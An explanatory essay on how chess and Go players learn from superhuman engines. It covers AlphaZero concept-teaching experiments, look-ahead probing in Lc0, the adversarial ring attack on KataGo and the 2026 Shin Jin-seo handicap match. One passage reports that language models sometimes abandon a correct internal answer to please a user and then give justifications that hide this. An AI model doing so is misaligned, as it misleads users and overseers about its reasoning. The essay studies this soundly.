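Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king is an old idea, but combining it with a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate attack is very unusual. A person can still explain this plan and test the explanation, as Ana tested hers about the wall.

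In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. In one continuation, White later pushes the b-pawn, which stands in front of White's king, and sacrifices it to open the position. The grandmaster gave good reasons for the queen move, saying it stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and prepares the push, but called the push itself "not natural".

It is less clear what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the pieces and restrain the opponent, but that would describe many good moves. They admit that the shared idea may not be obvious to a person. They compared the concept's vector with known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, but these hardly narrow it down. A grandmaster could learn the lesson of each puzzle without finding the concept they were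 supposed to share.

### Three phases and four grandmasters

In the first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, the grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

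| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). The journal article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16.

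Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right for the scores they describe. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Because they could only gain or lose whole puzzles, any results that fit these counts have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. That would still be unlikely to arise by chance if the 13 results were independent, but they came from only four players.

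The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and described some as "something new". One called a position "very complicated" and found it hard to know what to do. After seeing a solution, one described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". In these comments, the players were recognising ideas they had already been shown, and they knew that the moves came from AlphaZero. Their scores are better evidence, because nobody could have memorised the answers to the new puzzles.

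### Learning the concept or learning the test

The grandmasters' ordinary skill can explain the 13 puzzles they solved in the first phase, but not their improvement in the third, since that skill was the same in both. They might, however, have improved for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

The four grandmasters may have improved because they learned what kind of answer to expect. Suppose a grandmaster narrows every puzzle down to a natural move and an odd-looking one, and AlphaZero plays the odd-looking move in three puzzles out of four. If she always picks the natural move, she scores 25 per cent. In the second phase she notices that AlphaZero's moves tend to look odd. If she then picks the odd-looking move in 44 per cent of the puzzles, chosen at random, she can expect to score 47 per cent, an increase equal to the four grandmasters' whole improvement.

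Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have become more inclined to look for complicated and surprising moves. They think this is less likely for grandmasters at this level, who look for such moves anyway. But the grandmasters had missed three quarters of the moves in the first phase, so a hint to look for such moves could still have helped them a lot.

The grandmasters' scores may also have risen because they had practiced with the puzzles, or because the third phase happened to get easier ones. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, one easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points. Dividing the puzzles at random prevents a systematic advantage for the third phase, but it doesn't guarantee that such small sets are equally difficult.

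The researchers had controlled for this problem in the networks by training some of them on random positions. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, though it would have been fairly easy to provide because each player studied different concepts. In the third phase, each player could also have solved puzzles from the concepts that another player had studied. If players improved just as much on those puzzles, general experience with AlphaZero's moves would explain the gain. Improvement only on the concepts they had studied would make the case for learning much stronger, even with four people.

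The teaching method may also have held the grandmasters back. They saw AlphaZero's lines but could not try their own moves and see what was wrong with them, as anyone with a public engine can. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this, along with more time and more participants. They call their result a proof of concept. The result makes it plausible that world champions can learn something from AlphaZero's examples that carries over to new positions, but it doesn't establish that the grandmasters learned the 13 concepts.

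### Look-ahead in a single pass

The grandmasters learned from lines that AlphaZero's search had produced. Researchers have since tried to find out whether the policy network also computes continuations before the search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Even without search, this network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

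In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the knight move because it resembles sacrifices that have worked before. But if the network has calculated the mate, its activations for h4 should already affect that choice.

This network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test the idea directly. They made a copy of the position with one small change that spoiled the solution, and ran the network on both. Then they replaced a single square's activations in the original run with those from the spoiled one, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

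In one of the later layers, replacing the activations for the square of White's second move had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important square in each puzzle that was not directly involved, the average effect was equivalent to a fall from 50 to only 37 per cent. A probe could also read White's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles that need calculation. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Their results show that the network can look ahead, but not that it does so in quiet positions, such as the one where AlphaZero moved its queen to d2.

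A year later, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of White's third and fourth moves as well, though the fourth was faint. In puzzles with two good lines, damaging the activations for one line often made the network choose the other, so the network apparently keeps more than one continuation available.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the line the same network has worked out does not always explain the move it plays. They determined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it has the solution at some layer but finally plays a different move.

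These puzzles also showed the usual signs of look-ahead. In 87 per cent of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the result rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chooses.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They adjusted the activations near the end so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. They found the adjustment using the terms for threats and king safety from Stockfish's old formula, so human concepts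 were still useful close to the layers where probes have trouble detecting them.

The full engine does better than its policy network alone. When the researchers ran the search that Lc0 uses in training, 93 per cent of the playouts went to the correct move on average. So explaining an engine's sacrifice may require showing how the search changed the network's first choice, and explaining that first choice requires describing the network's preference for safety, which outweighed its own calculation.

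### Explaining a move in words

None of these studies gives a player an explanation in sentences. Schut and colleagues chose to teach with lines of play partly because generated explanations can go wrong. Other researchers have trained programs to write chess commentary, using what people had written about games online. More recently, researchers have used language models such as ChessGPT. Such a model can write a fluent paragraph about an engine's move and principal variation.

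A language model that has seen only the moves might explain AlphaZero's bishop move by saying that White provokes a pawn move that weakens the king, so that a later queen sacrifice works. This is correct about chess, because White would be losing without the pawn on h6, and a player could learn from it. But the language model would have written the same explanation if AlphaZero had chosen the bishop move for a different reason.

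An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led to the choice. Testing this requires interfering with the engine. In this example, researchers could disturb the network's activations for h6 and see whether the bishop move becomes less likely, as Jenner and colleagues did with h4. They would also have to check whether the move came from the network or from the search. If White's attack on the king had no influence at any stage, the paragraph would be wrong about why AlphaZero chose the move, though it would still be a good chess lesson.

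A language model's explanation of a move is not necessarily more reliable when the model chose the move itself. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models had the right answer in their middle layers but gave a wrong one, for example because the user had shown them incorrect examples or seemed to want a different answer. A model's justification for such an answer could leave out both the correct answer and the reason the model abandoned it. As with AlphaZero, researchers can test an explanation by changing something it describes as decisive, inside the model or on the board, and checking whether the move changes.

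A true explanation of chess can still do harm if it contains more than a player can use, as in the experiments with simple two-person games. One could repeat the grandmaster study with three groups. The first would see only AlphaZero's lines, the second would also get a language model's explanation of each line, and the third would get the lines with equally fluent explanations that a strong player knows to be wrong. If the second group did no better on new puzzles than the first, the explanations did not help them solve the puzzles. If the third group liked its explanations as much as the second, players' approval would be a poor guide to whether an explanation is true.

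## Playing against the engine: a hidden weakness and the 2026 handicap match

Players who study with an engine mostly want to learn its strengths, but to beat it they also need to know its weaknesses. Nobody realised until 2022 that a program playing at a novice's level could beat KataGo in almost every game.

### A novice that beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained a program, the attacker, purely to beat KataGo. Its network started with random numbers, as KataGo's had, but it trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. KataGo's search treats the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo does. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find lines that worked only because KataGo would answer them badly.

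A player that moves at random learns little from losing every game to a superhuman one. The researchers therefore first trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. By the end, KataGo was using up to 131,072 visits a move. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

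An earlier attacker had exploited only a scoring technicality. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and this attacker got KataGo to pass while some stones it considered dead were still on the board. Under the computer rules in use, those stones counted. The trick stopped working when KataGo used as few as 32 search visits per move. The researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, then trained a new attacker.

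The new attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 at 4,096 visits a move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits a move, which would take a good home computer more than an hour. Yet after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, the attacker was rated about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, and it lost to a novice on the research team.

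### The ring

The liberties of a group of stones are the empty points next to it. The attack makes KataGo misjudge whether a large group is in danger of running out of liberties.

In a typical game, the attacker played White and opened so poorly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 White began a small square group that seemed unable to survive. KataGo surrounded it, as most players would, but the surrounding black stones joined up into a ring. From move 74 White slowly built a wall around the outside of the ring. At any point before White played move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere instead, and lost the whole ring and the game.

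The usual defence is for Black to capture the stones inside the ring before White closes in, which is simple because those stones have few liberties of their own. KataGo typically did not do this, and it estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before its ring was captured.

Wu suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a group has to pass from stone to stone through the network's layers. In an ordinary group it stops at the ends, but in a ring it can keep going round, and the network can't detect that the information is back where it started. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

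The researchers compared pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which either closed the ring or left a gap in it. The gap did not change the best move or which groups could be captured, and it changed the score by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In the network's 26th layer, two or three of the 256 sets of activations differed across the entire board. The comparison shows that the closed ring itself causes the mistake. It fits Wu's explanation but doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice.

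A deeper search sometimes finds the capture, but playouts go mainly to moves the network rates highly, which don't include defending a group that looks safe. In games that KataGo lost with ten million visits a move, the ring was beyond saving an average of about eight moves before the capture. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits a move, it chose a losing move in all five.

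### Learning the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He placed a group where the engine would surround it, then encircled the stones surrounding it and secured their capture before the engine began to defend them. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

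Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He then won while giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a professional would almost never lose to any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move each, and other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two other engines.

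The program that Pelrine learned the attack from was less adaptable than he was. It won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF, partly because its search still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo. Pelrine knew what the attack was meant to achieve, so he could change the details when an engine replied differently or started with nine extra stones. He needed to know that the network misjudged rings, but not why. By the tests that separate understanding from copying, his ability to adapt the attack is some of the best evidence that a person has understood something a Go program discovered.

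### Why years of study had missed it

KataGo had been public for more than three years by then, and professionals used it every day. They had found some weaknesses of Go engines because these came up in ordinary games. For example, engines misread ladders until Wu wrote code to work them out. Engines also misplayed some lines of Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated joseki, so Wu added many of its variations to KataGo's training.

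Closed rings are rare in ordinary games, and an expert has no reason to build towards one, because he would have to abandon a group and let his opponent take most of the board. Players were using KataGo to check their ideas. If an expert tried this one in analysis, KataGo would show a 99 per cent win rate for the other side, and he would sensibly conclude that the idea was bad, without checking whether the evaluation was right.

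Self-play was unlikely to expose the weakness because both sides use the same network. If the network wrongly rates one side's ring as safe, the other side usually won't try to capture it. The attacker found the weakness because its training rewarded only beating KataGo, however badly it played otherwise.

### Repairs that did not hold

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 visits a move. But after more training against the repaired network, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, still by capturing rings.

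In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested Wu's repair over a longer period and tried two of their own. They trained new attackers against each repaired engine. The table gives the win rates of the attackers that did best against deep search.

| Engine | Repair | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of practice with ring positions | 65% | 27% |
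| KataGo, May 2024 | Five more months, with positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo with special training | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New engine | A different type of network | not given | 78% |

The rise between the first two rows means that more practice had not solved the problem. It doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

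After this practice, KataGo was also still vulnerable to an unrelated trick. One attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it, so a dead group came back to life. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

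For the second repair, the team trained an attacker against KataGo, then KataGo against that attacker, and so on for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had seen but still often lost to a new one.

The third repair tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained an engine with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is self-play, in which an engine plays only against opponents that evaluate positions as it does.

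People see the new rings as minor variations. Anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all, and amateurs defend correctly nearly every time. KataGo learned to defend against the rings it had already faced, then lost to the next kind. Go players criticise each other for the same fault when they say someone has memorised a joseki without understanding it.

The most recent network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, and its program can now use transformers. These changes may have made the attack harder, but three earlier repairs failed, so the networks of 2026 could still be vulnerable.

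### The conditions in Seoul

Pelrine's wins are weak evidence of how close the best professionals have come to KataGo, because beating it by capturing a ring is not playing better Go in any ordinary sense. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in Seoul, on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, is better evidence, because accounts of his games describe conventional play with no sign of the ring attack.

Shin took Black with two handicap stones in every game. He had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while he was thinking. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model first sold in 2020, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the opening game. Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

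The handicap was worth about 18 points. The Korean news agency Yonhap puts Shin's lead before the first move of the third game at 18.5 points, with a win rate of 99 per cent. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, says the stones and extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances. Most people in the Go world were less optimistic. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and Yonhap reports that many would have considered a single win for Shin a success.

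The 99 per cent win rate and the talk of equal chances are compatible. KataGo's figure is for a game in which both sides play like KataGo, and a player that strong hardly ever loses an 18-point lead. Shin, however, could expect to lose some of the lead in every part of the game.

### Game one: the third move

White moves first in a handicap game, so the third move was only KataGo's second stone. Shin said afterwards that he had not expected it at all and that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves. He even felt like asking to restart the game.

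An automatically generated news summary, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*, describes the opening as a stone on a 4-4 point followed by a high approach, which is a stone on the fourth line near an opponent's corner. Players more often approach on the third line. If the description is right, the move was unusual but easy enough to understand. It worked because Shin had prepared for other moves. So many early moves are almost equally good that nobody can prepare for every combination.

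Even so, 羊城晚报 reports that Shin made no mistakes in the opening, although his lead gradually shrank. He had hoped to reach the middle game about 13 points ahead and hold on from there. His push at move 90 was slightly inaccurate, and after KataGo's reply he had to kill a white group in the centre. The coach of the Korean national team, commentating on the game, said a win was now almost impossible. The white group lived, Shin lost a large group in the lower left, and he resigned after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*.

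Shin most regretted letting the third move upset him. According to the newspaper, he could play the opening well without his preparation, so the surprise probably hurt his composure more than his score. The decisive mistake came 87 moves later, in a position he could not have studied.

### Game two: filling the board from memory

In the second game Shin aimed for Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the joseki that had once given engines so much trouble. Some of its variations run to more than 50 moves and fill a large part of the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that Shin wanted to leave KataGo less space to catch up.

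A joseki normally gives both players a fair result, so Shin could expect to keep most of his head start. Suppose he loses a tenth of a point to KataGo on each move he has to find for himself. If he had to find all 140 of his moves in a game, he would lose 14 of his 18 points. If he played 25 of them from memory without loss, he would lose only 11.5. A smaller open area also gives KataGo fewer chances to start a complicated fight.

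A human giving two stones would probably have avoided the joseki because Shin knew it by heart. But KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent will play like itself, so Shin's knowledge of the line did not affect its choice. The ring attacker had beaten KataGo by predicting its particular replies, but KataGo did not predict Shin's in the same way.

Shin could not rely on memory in the middle game. KataGo attacked, and at one point he thought he was going to lose. Another automatically generated summary, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, says his win rate never fell that far and was 89 per cent at a low point. Shin calmed down, found the right move and played the endgame accurately to win by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that the game lasted 290 moves and just under five hours, and calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

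### Game three: paying for simplicity

KataGo changed its opening again in the third game, starting on a 3-4 point in the corner. Shin answered calmly and stuck to the plan he had announced before the match of taking secure territory and avoiding fights.

A fight against an engine tests a player's nerves as well as his calculation. 羊城晚报 points out that when KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost sure it has already found an answer. Against another professional, he might suspect a bluff. He loses points if he backs down every time, but he may lose a group if he fights.

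Shin waited until the board favoured him before attacking at move 80. The attack gave him a large area from the top to the centre, which he turned into territory. He then repeatedly counted the score as he finished the game, and won by 11.5 points. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, reports that the game lasted 221 moves.

Shin's lead had shrunk from 18.5 points to 11.5. He probably gave up some of those seven points to keep the game simple, because a player that far ahead can accept losing half a point for a safer move. AlphaGo had played slack endgame moves for the same reason. Unlike AlphaGo, Shin had to judge for himself how many points he could safely give up.

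### How large the gap is

The two wins allow a rough estimate of how much the best human player loses to KataGo on each move:

| Game | Lead at the start | Final margin | Points lost | Shin's moves | Loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | about 18 | 4.5 | about 13.5 | 145 | 0.09 |
| Three | 18.5 | 11.5 | 7 | 110 | 0.06 |

These losses are net of KataGo's own small mistakes. The average excludes the first game because it ended in resignation, and including it would raise the average considerably. Still, in the games he won, Shin lost less than a tenth of a point per move.

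His rate of agreement with engines makes this more impressive. In the 2022 league study, he chose the engine's move 37.5 per cent of the time, well above the average of 28.5 per cent, but he still chose a different move more than 60 per cent of the time. At that rate he would have differed from KataGo on about 69 of his 110 moves in game three, and each difference would have lost him a net tenth of a point on average, so most of his own choices must have been nearly as good as the engine's.

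Such small losses are enough to make an even game almost hopeless. The best human player in 2022 had a rating of 3,845, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 playouts a move. In the usual rating formula, the weaker player's expected share of wins is:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(4500 - 3845)/400}} \approx 0.023$$

That is about one game in 44. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits a move to surpass the highest human rating on record. Both estimates are based on chains of games between engines, so they may be quite inaccurate for games against people. But they are consistent with the match, because a player who reliably loses seven points or more over a game will lose nearly every even game.

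KataGo's time limit helped Shin. His five hours, spread over 110 moves, gave him nearly three minutes a move, about eight times KataGo's 20 seconds. The estimates in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* imply that each doubling of the search adds roughly 150 rating points, so equal time, or three doublings, could have made KataGo about 450 points stronger, though the benefit may be smaller in searches that are already deep. Even so, 20 seconds on four graphics cards is probably enough for tens of thousands of visits, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

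Three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin and the engine precisely. If Shin had only a one in four chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two of the three about 16 per cent of the time. The match suggests that two stones is roughly the right handicap for him at these settings, and that earlier professionals, who mostly lost with two stones, needed more.

### What Shin had understood

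After the third game, Shin said he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). This is only partly true of the second game, where he relied on a joseki that players now study with engines. But in both wins he had to find most of his moves in positions nobody had seen before, so he could not have kept his losses to a tenth of a point a move by memory alone.

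It is harder to say how much of this he had learned from engines. 羊城晚报 reports that he spends more than ten hours a day with them, but he is also the most talented player of his generation. No professional from before 2016 ever played KataGo with two stones, so there is nothing to compare him with. Lee Sedol at his best might have lost 15 or 30 points a game to it.

The match shows that Shin understood KataGo as an opponent. He knew it would gain a little almost everywhere, so he filled the board early in one game and kept the next one quiet. That plan depended on a large lead. Shin has said he would like to try again on less favourable terms. He could, for instance, take Black without giving komi, an advantage of about seven points. If he really loses only seven points a game to KataGo, those games would be close to even, but he would have to fight because he could no longer give up half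 a point for safety.

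## Why so much superhuman play could be understood

Shin lost less than a tenth of a point per move in the games he won, yet he says he still does not understand every move KataGo recommends. Players explained the early 3-3 invasion within months and learned to capture rings, but nobody has found the plan behind a 545-move chess win. At least six explanations could account for the successes. Each also implies something about the failures, so it can be tested against them.

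| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Checking: players can play a move out | People understand whatever they can follow to the end |
| Shared ideas: engine and player have the same rules and goal, and many of the same concepts | Moves become baffling where the goals differ or familiar concepts run out |
| Small gap: the engine's move is only slightly better than a professional's | The smallest improvements are the easiest to understand |
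| Questioning: a public engine answers without limit | Understanding follows access, and unexplained moves become rare |
| Motive: professionals need to learn and have a tradition of teaching | Useful moves get explained and useless ones don't |
| Selection: people remember the explained moves, and hindsight makes them look clear | A random sample of engine moves contains far fewer explained ones than the famous examples |

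### Moves that anyone can check

Being able to play out the line that follows a move is not enough to understand the move. A player can follow the 545-move win to mate, with a database to confirm each move, and still see no plan in it.

People can understand some very long wins yet fail to understand much shorter ones. Two knights can't force mate against a lone king, because the defender runs out of legal moves just before the mate, which is a draw. A pawn can give the defender a legal move, so having one can lose the game. The attacker blocks the pawn with one knight, drives the king towards a corner with the other pieces, and then releases the pawn at the right moment. Troitsky, a composer of chess studies, analysed this ending in depth, and André Chéron, a French champion of the 1920s, extended his work. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*,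 databases later confirmed much of what they had found and showed that the longest win takes 115 moves. Roycroft had a complete database for two bishops against a knight, but could not find a method for a phase of that ending that lasts little more than 20 moves.

Checking explanations has mainly helped players reject wrong ones. Zhou Ruiyang found a threat that refuted his group's explanation of an AlphaGo move, and the three professionals then found a better explanation. Even rejecting a wrong explanation is difficult in a quiet Go position, because playing further moves only leads to another engine evaluation.

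### Ideas that belong to the game

Engines and human players follow the same rules in all these cases, so the rules alone can't explain why people understood some moves and not others. A difference in goals did matter. People ridiculed AlphaGo's slack endgame moves when they assumed it was playing for points, but could explain them once they considered that it was trying to maximize its chance of winning.

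The explanation that people and engines share concepts is harder to test, because one can always say afterwards that people understood a move because they had the right concept. Engines trained without human games offer a fairer test. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki before it replaced some of them, and AlphaZero arrived at roughly the piece values that beginners learn. If people could follow AlphaGo only because it had begun by imitating them, AlphaGo Zero should have been much stranger than it was. Many human concepts seem to come from the game itself, and a strong player will find them without being taught.

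Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. One of their chess positions looks like a new use of existing knowledge. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the kingside. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which by its evaluation is the only way to keep its advantage. Any club player knows what regrouping is but would not think of doing it in this position.

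Go players have also drawn a general idea from the engines. Nate Morse told Lantz that people expected to copy new patterns, but the real lesson was that a player can stop any pattern early if the rest of the board justifies it. The 3-3 invasion without its last four moves is one example. A player who understands the idea can apply it to a corner sequence she hasn't seen an engine play.

Shared concepts don't guarantee understanding, however. Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games in Seoul, but couldn't weigh all the details of the resulting positions as accurately.

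This suggests a narrower explanation, that people understand a move when a few familiar ideas account for most of its value. In Ana's game, the open space in front of the wall accounted for most of the difference between the engine's move and hers. But if another move were better by 0.3 points because it helped slightly in ten different places, removing one of these benefits would only reduce the advantage to about 0.27, a change too small to notice between two searches. However long she searched with the engine, she wouldn't find a single reason that explained the move, because it has none.

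The narrower version fits the ring attack, the 3-3 invasion and Nunn's account of queen against rook. It also fits the failures, but only in hindsight, since nobody has shown that the long endgame wins have no simple description. Researchers could test this version by measuring how much of each move's advantage depends on its most important feature, before asking strong players to explain the moves. If the version is right, the measurements should predict which moves the players can explain.

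### The size of the gap

The best professionals are close to the engine, and they may be close to perfect play too. Morse believes that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. Nobody can check this, but if he is right, even a perfect player would have gained only about 0.2 points per move on Shin in the two games Shin won.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suspect that small improvements are the hardest to learn from, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. A bad mistake usually allows a reply that shows what was wrong with it, but a move that loses a tenth of a point may look good until the end of the game.

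In chess, a handful of moves can account for most of the difference an engine makes. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) considers games between equally strong players in which White consults an engine on a few well-chosen moves. White's average score rises from 0.51 points a game without help to 0.67 with one engine move and 0.91 with four. By the usual rating formula, four engine moves raise White's performance by nearly 400 rating points. Players who want to know what the engine does better can therefore concentrate on a few large differences, which may be one reason so many "computer moves" had a definite point that people could find.

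The gap in overall skill between humans and engines fits the record of what people have understood better than the gap per move does. No human could win the longest chess endings against perfect defence, and nobody understands them. But people may play these endings badly because they don't understand them, in which case the gap results from the lack of understanding rather than causing it.

### Unlimited questions

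Some of the best early explanations came from people who had no access to an engine as strong as AlphaGo. Kierulf partly explained move 37 on the day it was played, and amateurs found the reply to Lee's wedge within hours. Roycroft could query his database freely, yet he only partly mastered the ending he was studying.

Access to endgame tables has kept growing. Lichess' *Op1* announces 63 tebibytes of free tables for many practical eight-piece positions, which anyone can consult on the site's analysis board. A beginner with a phone can now look up the best move in positions that no grandmaster could play perfectly. The tables still give only a move and a result, as they did for Roycroft.

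Questioning the engines helps explain the pace of change, since professionals' openings clearly improved only after Leela Zero's release. It doesn't explain why Shin and Kim Chae-young still find some moves incomprehensible after years of daily access. Nobody has counted such moves, so their number may be falling.

A player's own copy of the engine may not reproduce the move the player wants to understand. Morse says that KataGo on its normal settings would almost never play the third move that upset Shin in the first Seoul game. Anyone who used a copy at home to find out why the move was good would probably have found that it recommended a different one.

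### Reasons to learn

*A Database as a Second* observes that endgame databases had largely left grandmaster play unchanged, but describes an exception. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned their game, stopping play to finish it later. The position could lead to two bishops against a knight, so Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending, and he won. He was one of the thirteen experts Roycroft had written to, most of whom never answered, and the game apparently gave him a stronger reason to study a database than the letter had.

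Players have no such reason to study the 545-move win. It involves no pawns and only five pieces besides the kings, so at most five captures are possible. At least one stretch without a capture must therefore last about 90 moves, and the defender could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Perhaps nobody has found the plan because nobody has tried hard enough.

But a lack of motive can't explain every failure. Roycroft wanted to master his ending and did not, and Shin's career depends on moves he can't always explain. To test how much motive matters, someone could offer a large prize for a short written method that lets a master win one of the long endings without a computer. If good players tried for years and nobody won, a lack of interest would no longer be a plausible explanation.

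### The moves people remember

Engine play can look much more comprehensible than it is if teachers tend to write about the moves they can explain. Suppose professionals can explain 100 of 1,000 puzzling engine moves, and teachers write about 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. They will publish 80 explained moves and 45 unexplained ones, so readers will find explanations for 64 per cent of the moves in print, although professionals can explain only 10 per cent of the original 1,000.

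Some of the recorded examples were selected in this way. Morse points out that the ring attack happened to be very easy for people to understand, and thinks that is why it became famous. He sees no reason why KataGo's other weaknesses should be as simple. Schut and colleagues deliberately showed the grandmasters only concepts that another network had managed to learn.

But even the famous surprises didn't all get good explanations. Of the eight AlphaGo surprises whose reception can be dated, only three soon had a clear explanation: Lee's wedge, the slack endgame moves and the early 3-3 invasion. Move 37 had a partial one. In a random sample of engine moves, a smaller share would probably have clear explanations, although the sample would also contain many ordinary moves that need none.

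Hindsight is also a problem, because professionals explain a move already knowing that the engine chose it. If researchers told them that inferior moves were the engine's, and they explained those just as well as the real ones, their explanations would be worth very little.

Neither selection nor hindsight can explain what people have done in new positions. Pelrine adapted the ring attack to engines and handicaps it had not been designed for. Leko worked out a strategy overnight and beat the rook defence with it. These examples are also selected, but each shows that someone had learned more than how to agree with a computer.

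### A ranking

The strongest explanation is the narrower version of shared ideas, that experts can understand a move only if a few familiar ideas account for most of its value. No other explanation covers both why experts could understand engines that had never seen a human game and why they could not understand a win that anyone can check. Selection is the second strongest. It probably accounts for much of the impression that superhuman play is comprehensible, but not for experts' successes in new positions.

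Checking ranks third. It does not produce explanations, but without it players would have kept many wrong ones. Questioning an engine ranks just below because it mostly makes checking faster. Motive helps decide which moves people study and may eventually explain why nobody understands the longest endgames. The small gap ranks last because its main prediction is probably wrong, although it explains how Shin can play nearly as well as KataGo without understanding all of its moves.

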